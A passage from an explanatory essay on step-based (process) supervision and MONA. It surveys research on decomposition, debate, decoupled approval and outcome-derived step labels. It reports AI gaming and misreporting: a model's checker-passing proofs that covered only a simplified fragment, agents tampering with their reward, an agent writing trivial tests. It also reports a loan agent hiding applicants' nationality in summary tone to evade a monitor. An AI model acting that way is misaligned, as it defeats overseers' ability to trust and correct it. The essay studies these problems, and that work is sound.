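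*CodeWalk* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how well models join parts together. It asks them to prove that programs made of several connected functions behave as specified. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time with one function and 35% with three. It would have succeeded 83% of the time with three if the functions were the only things that could fail and they failed independently. Much of the remaining loss probably arises because each function's stated guarantees must also be strong enough for the functions that rely on them. Kimi K3 did worse with one function (87.9%) but better with three (57.9%, against a predicted 68%), so success with single functions was a poor guide to success at combining them.

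No model solved a task with ten functions. In 19 of those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a proof that the automatic checker accepted, but the proof left out required parts of the specification and covered only a simplified fragment. A single model wrote each whole program, so *CodeWalk* shows that joins between functions are hard to get right but doesn't measure how often an overseer of separate steps would miss a bad one.

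Other work suggests that good decomposition keeps much of its value. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) studied a web-task system in which one part sets subgoals and another carries them out. The more subgoals the system completed, the more often the whole task succeeded. The rank correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.503 before the researchers trained the two parts together and 0.516 after. The subgoals were therefore meaningful milestones even without that training, but with a correlation of about 0.5, subgoal completion still did not match the final result in many tasks.

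Training on the parts alone can fall short in a different way. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, trained a small web agent on about 3,100 short demonstrations of single skills, such as dragging an item or filtering a list. Its success at single skills on unfamiliar websites rose by 24.9 percentage points, but this didn't translate directly into success at full tasks. They then added a planner, which splits the task into steps and hands each one to the trained agent. The planner is a copy of the original model without the skill training, and it sees the current page and a report of what the agent just did. With it, success on full tasks rose by 19.4 points, and by 9.3 to 20 points on three outside tests.

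This result is encouraging for supporters of process-based supervision because nobody trained the combined system on whole tasks. Something still had to see the whole task while the agent worked, but it didn't have to be very capable, at least for errands on a website.

Teams of agents, much like chains of subtasks, lose information when work passes from one part to the next. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed seven systems in which several language models cooperate, and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. They grouped the causes into poor specification of the task, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. In one case, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the agent that needed it. Changing one system's workflow improved its success by 9.4%, so developers can fix some of these problems without a better model.

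Often no single step can be blamed for a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes often interact. Splitting the work among agents may not be worthwhile anyway. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or outperforms a team at much lower cost.

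By contrast, *ProST* found that its gradual training reduced every category of error, and failures of coordination between agents the most. Training subtask by subtask evidently doesn't have to leave the connections between subtasks weak.

### Ought's experiments on real papers

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested decomposition on questions about research papers. They started with a simple chain of language model calls and compared its answers with correct ones. For each wrong answer, they searched the record for the part that failed, then improved or subdivided that part. Then they repeated the process.

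| Task | Simple chain | Improved chain |
|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? (48 papers) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 papers) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? (135 groups) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (100 questions) | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, though the samples are small. The errors are just as useful, because they show how a chain fails when its parts are working. In the third task, one part picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. In about 80% of the errors, the chain answered that the paper didn't mention the matter when it did. In all 51 of these cases, the chosen paragraph didn't mention it, so an overseer who saw only the paragraph and the answer would have had to approve the answer.

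Even when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose only to 77%. For some other questions, the system had picked a paragraph that described the treatment groups, but without the surrounding text it wasn't clear which trial they belonged to. The researchers had a model add the missing context to each paragraph. Compared with the same chain without this step, accuracy rose from 55% to 65% at identifying the trials, but fell from 78% to 75% at identifying the groups and from 61% to 54% at describing how well people kept to treatment. The added context also brought in noise, so changing what one step passes to the next can help with one question and hurt another.

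The placebo task shows that steps can sound right without helping much. The researchers wrote a chain that copied their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, describe each one, ask whether any received a placebo, then ask whether participants could tell which group they were in. This chain produced almost none of the improvement. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, the last question led it to answer that participants might have been able to tell, so its conclusion was uncertain. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking, for each paragraph separately, whether there was a placebo. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%.

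Reading every intermediate result let the researchers discover that the sensible chain of steps was useless. But they always had the correct answers, which showed them where to look. Their findings therefore don't show how well an overseer would find a bad connection between steps without outcomes to work back from, as with Ought's thirty-year forecasts.

Reppert and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Press and colleagues, in which language models got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered every part correctly. Having the models write out their reasoning and ask themselves follow-up questions narrowed this gap. Today's models would presumably do far better on those questions, but the *CodeWalk* results suggest that the gap persists on harder material.

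### A million steps without a mistake

The strongest evidence for very small steps comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed it without an error, using a small model that makes a mistake roughly once in several hundred moves or less often. An agent that makes a mistake once in a thousand moves would have only a 37% chance of getting through the first thousand without one.

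Their system calls the model afresh for every move. Several calls answer the same question independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. If one call is right with probability *p*, and the wrong calls all agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few additional votes per move. This works only if the steps are small. An agent that made a hundred moves at a time with a 1% error rate per move would get all of them right in only 37% of attempts, and the system would have to generate many long answers before enough of them matched.

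Meyerson and colleagues chose a task that suits the method unusually well:

- Every agent received the full strategy, so nobody had to work out a plan.
- An agent needed only that strategy, the present positions of the disks and the previous move.
- The steps were all alike, and each had one right answer, so the system could compare votes exactly.
- The researchers knew the right answers, and could measure the error rate on a sample before starting.
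- Mistakes rarely coincided. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

The most important difference from the literature review is in the joins. Each agent in the puzzle passes on only the new positions of the disks, which can't contain a hidden assumption about units, and the agents vote on those positions together with the move. The vote therefore checks every join, and the term that lowered the review's chances to 56% disappears.

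Voting also depends on different calls making different mistakes. Even in the puzzle, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. The researchers discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, partly because these were more likely to go wrong in the same way. In the iron review, a hundred copies of a model that all read "325 mg" as the weight of iron would agree, and they would also agree on haemoglobin if the question's wording led them to it.

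Meyerson and colleagues say they tested carrying out a plan, not devising one. For them, the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split this finely. In early trials of a more general version, agents voted on how to split a problem as well as on the answers, and the first results on multiplying large numbers were promising. Unlike multiplication, though, a literature review doesn't produce a result that can be checked exactly.

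### Flaws that nobody can locate

The failures so far have been accidents, but *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a way to produce them on purpose. It reports tests of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The judge can't check a whole long argument, so the debaters pick out one disputed part, then a part of that part, until the question is small enough to judge. In these tests, people played the debaters and argued over physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, though neither side could tell where.

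Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and also that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater couldn't always say which one without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found the arguments about physics harder to tell from honest ones.

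To build such an argument, a dishonest debater strings together supporting claims that sound relevant and would each have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. With ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The argument is almost certainly broken, but the honest debater can say only that each claim might be false. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every part, so the two look nearly the same to the judge.

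How well spot checks work depends on how many false steps it takes to break the argument. If one step in a thousand is false and the argument needs them all, checking 50 steps at random finds the flaw 5% of the time. If an argument fails only when at least a fifth of its steps are false, 14 checks will expose a bad one about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to sample, and they think many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Even their honest arguments ran to about 30 claims with less than half of the detail filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of each claim.

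This matters for process-based supervision because decomposition, too, depends on someone being able to find the fault by following a series of small questions. An expert may also be rightly confident of something for reasons that can't be put in a short form a layperson could check. Any approved chain of reasoning must then consist of reasons other than the expert's real ones.

If each claim in an argument is a separate step, MONA removes the incentive to build an argument whose flaws no overseer can find. But an agent that puts the whole argument into a single proposal earns approval for all of it at once, so training could still teach it to write such arguments.

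Researchers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have since proposed another form of debate in which one side breaks the problem into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. That condition resembles Barnes and Christiano's robustness. The proof doesn't show how well people or models would judge these debates.

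### Judging each step in view of the whole

An overseer who judges a subtask in isolation can't make the forecast that MONA requires. An overseer who can see the whole review would probably catch the conflict between the two dose tables, and would have a fair chance of noticing that several papers describe the same trial. Accumulated rounding is harder to catch, because she has to compare the summary with the original papers, not just the previous draft. She won't catch a wrong goal if she misunderstood the question too.

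Seeing the whole takes time, as Byrnes's aeroplane example suggested. Suppose a task has 300 steps and each takes a minute to read.

| Who reads what | Reading time |
|---|---|
| One overseer reads each step once, in order | 5 hours |
| Three auditors each check one random step, after reading everything before it | about 7.5 hours |
| A new overseer for every step reads everything before it | about 750 hours |

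If different people do the audits, checking one step in a hundred therefore takes more reading than following the entire task once. Having one person follow everything takes the least reading, but that person's blind spots then affect all 300 judgements, so the failures become correlated.

Real records are longer than this. Those Pan and colleagues examined averaged about 15,000 lines, so a person reading 50 lines a minute would need five hours for each. Training an agent takes thousands of attempts, so models would have to do most of the reading, and that brings back the weaknesses of model graders.

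A remedy that takes less effort is to make someone responsible for checking the joins. *Eureka* (2026), a system that splits scientific problems among agents, treats a parent task as finished only if every subtask passes and a separate check finds that the merged parts are consistent, fit together and share assumptions. *Eureka* calls this check one of the easiest conditions to leave out. In the iron review, if checks caught and repaired nine in ten bad joins, each join would hold 99.7% of the time and the chance of a correct review would rise from 37% to 63%.

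Checking neighbouring subtasks isn't always enough, though, because tables made ten subtasks apart can also conflict. Checking every pair among twenty subtasks would take 190 comparisons. It would take far less work to write the units, the kind of patient and the measure of benefit on one sheet and check each subtask against it, but the sheet would cover only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down.

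Timing also matters. Suppose the overseer approves a dose table at subtask 4 and finds the clash at subtask 12. Under MONA, the low rating for subtask 12 does not affect the agent's training on subtask 4. The agent will learn to state its units at subtask 4 only if the overseer starts asking for them there in later reviews. Training on whether the finished review was right would teach the agent this automatically, so developers will be tempted to add that signal.

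A wrong goal is the easiest of these failures to prevent, because the person who wants the review can check the clarified question before the other nineteen subtasks begin. In the iron example, they might catch the error just by seeing the word "haemoglobin".

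## How results re-enter step-based training

If a literature-review agent keeps confusing its units, its developer could ask the overseer to check for unit errors, or could reward the agent whenever the finished review is right. Critics expect developers to keep choosing to reward results. Step supervision can produce weaker agents, models that learn to please their graders, and parts that don't fit together, and training on results offers a quick fix for each. After enough of these fixes, the agent learns from results much as it would have without step supervision, and it games them again. Results can also influence training without anyone choosing to use them, through an overseer's forecasts or the data used to train a model that scores steps.

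### Two kinds of system that sustain themselves

Ought describes both outcome-based and process-based optimization as attractors, arrangements that a system tends to stay in once it gets close. A system sensibly divided into steps can still be pulled towards outcome-based optimization. Suppose one part extracts passages from papers, another summarizes them, and the developer adjusts both together to raise users' ratings of the final answers. The extractor might start putting the strongest study first, while the summarizer starts giving the most weight to whichever study comes first. Ratings go up, but people can no longer judge an extract properly unless they know about this habit. After many such adjustments, the parts no longer do the jobs people gave them, and results are the only useful signal left to train on.

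Process-based systems could also keep themselves process-based if they were advanced enough. In Ought's account, every action starts as a proposal with reasons, and another part of the system checks it for errors before anything happens. For example, a component might propose changing the extractor because a trial raised the ratings. The checker would reject the change because the higher ratings wouldn't justify an extractor whose job no longer made sense on its own.

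Ought admits that this makes the pull towards process look much narrower than the pull towards results. The checker protects only its own system, so it can't stop a competitor from training everything on ratings and attracting more users. It also depends on a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and those that don't, and that line can blur, as in Ought's example of a search engine. People define what makes a search result trustworthy and train a small network for each part of the definition. A tiny additional network then learns from users' ratings how much weight to give each part. Few people would object to that, but the next developer might let the ratings adjust one of the other networks too, and no single change would clearly cross the line.

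The checker also has to turn down measurable gains to preserve clarity, which nobody can measure. That seems hard to keep up without outside support, and Ought expects some. It thinks that if early advanced AI systems cause trouble, people will probably see the advantage of supervising process and switch to it for the most important uses, provided someone has already worked out how. Laws on algorithmic transparency might help. Farquhar and colleagues hope for a coalition behind AI designs that are good enough rather than as powerful as possible, and they call this a gamble. Ought also thinks the better process-based systems become, the less pressure there will be to optimize them for results. The loss of competence therefore affects how long step supervision lasts as well as how useful it is.

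### Six ways to produce approval

A developer who refuses to train on results still needs a source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct that approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Their loan task shows the differences. In it, an agent writes a summary that an overseer approves or disapproves of, and the agent can raise its reward by hinting at the applicant's nationality in the summary.

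1. The overseer forecasts how well they would do if they finished the task themselves. No result enters except what the overseer has learned from earlier work. A coded hint about nationality earns nothing unless the overseer would use it. An agent can still make a summary seem more useful than it is, but it gets no credit for preparing anything the overseer couldn't complete.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the summary will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It could let in a little information about results if the overseer knows the agent's record. An overseer who has noticed that odd summaries often lead to high rewards might approve them without understanding why.
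3. The overseer hands the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. The predictor may work out what reward the task will earn and how. Traders who spot the hidden nationality could bet on a high reward, the case in which Lindner accepted that MONA fails.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases approval on the reward they achieve. A measured result now enters training. The agent gains nothing from tricks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but it can gain by nudging the overseer into completing one unknowingly.
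5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on what happens there. A perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Real simulators leave things out, so the agent at least has no incentive to exploit whatever its simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues think this is better than nothing, but that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.
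6. The overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward, exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Every result enters, and any trick that raises the reward pays off. The training is myopic in name only.

The items in the list up to the prediction market forecast results, and those from the overseer finishing the task onward measure them. This boundary is less reliable than it looks, because an accurate forecast of the reward has the same flaws as the reward.

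Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting. Heath began testing it in the small grid with the camera, but didn't try basing approval on what happens when the overseer or the agent finishes the task. His learned overseer doesn't fit neatly into the list. It learned from how earlier attempts ended, but with labels that separated intended behaviour from gaming. Such labels are easy to produce on a grid, where anyone can recognise gaming, but a developer who could label gaming as reliably in a real task would have less need of MONA.

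### When a frozen model finishes the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues tested one way of basing approval on results. A frozen model (one that training no longer changes) read the agent's summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary, replacing a model's rating. The training was still myopic, and the agent had no reason to cooperate with its later self.

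The agent instead learned to cooperate with the frozen model by encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, they found that the decisions again depended on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the frozen model accepts a borderline applicant 70% of the time after a cheerful summary and 40% after a gloomy one. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the decision matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't. If the recorded answer is "accept", a cheerful summary gets 0.4 on average (0.7 − 0.3) and a gloomy one −0.2. If it is "reject", a cheerful summary gets −0.4 and a gloomy one 0.2. Nationality always predicts the recorded answer in this data, so the agent gets the most reward by being cheerful about some nationalities and gloomy about others.

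Two summaries from the ordinary training show what such a code looks like. The agent wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed the applicant to an Englishwoman with the same finances, it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income". A monitor searching for mentions of nationality would find none in either summary.

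The frozen model only had to react to cheerful and gloomy wording as most readers do, without understanding the code. A person who finished the task might react the same way. Keeping the decision-maker fixed stops it from learning a code together with the agent, but the agent can still learn to influence its decisions.

In the comments on the MONA blog post, one reader suggested letting a weaker, trusted model make the decisions while training a stronger model only on whether the weaker one liked its advice. The weaker model could also learn which advice works. Another reader pointed out that a weaker model trained on the task's reward would learn to accept whatever advice raised that reward, and would then stop restraining the stronger model. The first reader answered that the reward would affect the stronger model only through ideas the weaker one could understand.

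Both sides are partly right, because the outcome depends on how much the weaker model trains on results. If it never does, the arrangement is close to MONA. If it trains on them heavily, its approval becomes a forecast of the reward. With a little training it falls somewhere in between, and another participant warned that nothing guarantees what it will do. A developer might well train the weaker model on results if its forecasts were poor. Each round of correction would improve the forecasts, but it would also give results more influence over the agent's training.

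### Grading an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate an action from its grade in a different way. They were concerned with agents that tamper with the grade, for instance by interfering with whatever records it. In decoupled approval, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the overseer to grade the other, and training uses only that grade.

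Suppose an agent can pick an apple, which the overseer grades 1, or press a button, which the overseer grades 0. Pressing the button also adds 5 to the grade recorded at that step. If the agent chooses each action half the time and is graded on the action it takes, picking the apple gets 1 and pressing the button gets 5, so it learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, the agent is graded on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so the button inflates half the grades for both actions. The apple then averages 3.5 and the button 2.5, so the agent learns to pick apples even though the overseer knows nothing about the tampering.

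The researchers tested this in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's grade, and the agent could push the blocks. The table shows the agents after training. Those in the first and last rows trained on rewards, and the two between them trained one step at a time on approval.

| How the agent trained | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
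|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it couldn't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic training accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across a block but didn't look for one. Decoupling removed most of the rest. The 6% that remained is probably accidental, since an agent with nothing to gain from tampering did it at the same rate. The pattern was similar with a second learning method, where tampering fell from 26% to 12%. Each of these figures is an average of only two training runs.

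Decoupled approval protects the channel that carries the grade, but results can still affect the grade itself. In this experiment, approval came from a network that had already learned the task from its true rewards. If those rewards had favoured a harmful trick, the network would have approved each step of it, and decoupling would have passed on that approval unchanged.

The method also assumes that tampering changes every grade at a given moment by the same amount. The researchers worry about a personal assistant that changes its users to make them easier to satisfy. An assistant that put people in a generous mood would roughly fit the assumption, but one that taught them to like a particular kind of answer would not, because it would raise some grades more than others.

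MONA protects the channel more simply, by having the overseer grade each action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues describe the same arrangement, with a person grading every proposed action, but consider it impractical. Their own method lets the overseer take time to grade while the agent keeps working.

### Step labels made from answers

Results can enter training even earlier, when a developer builds the model that scores the steps. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated the labels automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step in a mathematical solution as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, they had a 7-billion-parameter language model finish the solution eight times from that step and compared its answers with the answer key.

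Wang and colleagues considered two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of the eight attempts from a step that reach the right answer, while a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They trained their step scorer on hard labels because these suited standard software. A step that leads to the right answer once in eight attempts therefore gets the same label as one that always does. A false step can also count as good if an attempt later corrects or cancels the mistake, and they accept that their definition introduces some noise.

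Math-Shepherd resembles the frozen-model experiment because it scores a step by what another model achieves by continuing from it. Farquhar and colleagues name it among several automatic methods that break their rule that approval must not depend on an action's consequences. Their blog post makes the same point about step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

In mathematics this does limited damage, because nothing a model writes can change the answer key. It would do much more damage in MONA's programming task, where a model writes the tests for its own program. Suppose a developer labelled a set of tests by having another model write eight programs and checking how many passed. Almost any program would pass trivial tests, so those tests would get the highest possible label. A scorer trained on such labels would then approve trivial tests immediately, and myopic training would teach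 the model to write them, which MONA is supposed to prevent.

Later researchers have continued to derive step signals from answers. TreeRPO, a 2025 method, branches each solution into a tree and trains at the intermediate steps, but it still relies on automatic checks of the answers. VeriGate, which Agrawal and colleagues developed and compared with TreeRPO, uses step scores only when every answer to a problem is wrong, which seems to keep results out of those updates. But one of the two scorers they tried was Math-Shepherd, so its step scores still carried information from the answers to other problems. Deriving step signals from answers may be harder to avoid for agents, whose individual actions are often not clearly right or wrong.

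A scorer can also take a step's consequences into account without an answer key. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses a language model to check each step of a solution with the later steps in view, including the conclusion. This is compatible with MONA if the developer treats the whole written solution as one step, but not if the steps are an agent's separate actions in the world, because the judge would then see the later results that MONA hides from it.

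Step scorers don't have to learn from answers, though. Gadetsky and colleagues built theirs by having a larger model estimate where the first mistake was, and in mathematics, training models with it worked about as well as training them on answers. A developer can therefore tell little from the name "process reward model" about whether results are in the training, and has to know where the labels came from.

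### When choosing becomes training

A developer can measure an agent's results without training on them, for example by running its finished programs on hidden tests to find out how good it is. If nobody changes the agent because of the score, the agent isn't being optimized for it.

Choosing among finished answers is also fairly harmless, because it affects which answer a user gets but doesn't change the model. Wang and colleagues used their step scorer both to train a model with 7 billion parameters and to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem. Training raised the model's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, and picking among the trained model's solutions raised it further to 43.5%. If the developer then trained the model to imitate the chosen solutions, that would be training on results, as DeepMind did in its 2022 study by training a model on whichever of the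 model's 96 solutions reached the right answer. An agent can't send 256 versions of an email and keep the best, but an overseer could choose among 256 drafts.

Choosing among overseers by their agents' results can bring pressure from those results back into training. Suppose a developer tries ten overseers for the agent that writes its own tests, trains one agent under each, and keeps the overseer whose agent gets the best results. One overseer happens to like short tests, so its agent learns to write trivial ones and its programs pass nearly all of them. If the developer compares overseers by how many of these tests the programs pass, the developer keeps the lenient overseer and trains every later agent under it. Those agents also learn to write trivial tests, even though no step ever received credit for a result. Hidden tests would have favoured a stricter overseer, so it matters a great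 deal whether the agent can influence the result that the developer uses.

It also matters how often the developer chooses among candidate agents and whether each choice builds on the last. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has learned a trick that raises its measured result. If the developer trains 20 candidates and keeps the best, the chance that any of them has the trick is about 2%. A single choice among a few candidates can select for common tricks but will usually miss rare ones.

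Repeated selection can find rare tricks if each new set of candidates starts from the previous winner. Suppose a trick has three parts, each part appears in one candidate in 20, and a candidate with any given part gets a better result than every candidate without it. All three parts appear together in one candidate in 8,000, so choosing once among 20 candidates would find the whole trick about 0.25% of the time. Three rounds of 20, each starting from the last winner, would find it at least 26% of the time, because each round has a 64% chance of adding the next part. Selective breeding works the same way, and it is reasonable to call this kind of selection training.

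There is no exact point at which this happens. Most developers will use results for some choices, such as when to stop training and which saved version to keep. A developer who wants to preserve step supervision can limit the damage by making few such choices, using results that the agent can't influence, and not starting each round from the previous round's best version. The last rule gives up a lot, since most engineering makes progress by starting from the best version so far.

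### What developers did when step scores fell short

In 2025 and 2026, researchers whose step scores failed usually went back to using final answers in training. DeepSeek dropped its process reward model and trained its reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for about a tenth of the problems, which stopped models from gaming their step grader.

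Agrawal and colleagues explain this choice most fully. They found that a strong step scorer roughly matched the answer key on a standard set of mathematics problems but gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder ones, where a model most needed help. They therefore made step scores only a fallback in VeriGate. They also tried adding the two signals together on every problem, but considered this less principled because the developer has to choose how much weight to give each.

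These cases support the prediction that weak step scores tempt developers to train on results, at least where reliable answers are easy to obtain. They all come from mathematical reasoning, where bringing answers back was sensible and did little obvious harm. The researchers mostly wanted better mathematics and had no safety reason to keep answers out. The cases therefore provide little evidence about a company that adopts step supervision because it distrusts its measure of results.

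No developer appears to have reported training a widely used agent on approval alone, so there seem to be no public cases of one giving it up. The absence of such cases is poor evidence for the drift that critics describe, but it does suggest that few developers are adopting step supervision. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, so the lack of adoption partly follows their advice.

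It also means that few people are building the know-how that Ought believed developers would need before a crisis. When a commenter on the MONA post asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen to bring out gaming, one of the researchers replied that the team had tried more realistic settings but had found it very hard at the time to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The researcher expected that this had since become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped someone else would run the tests.
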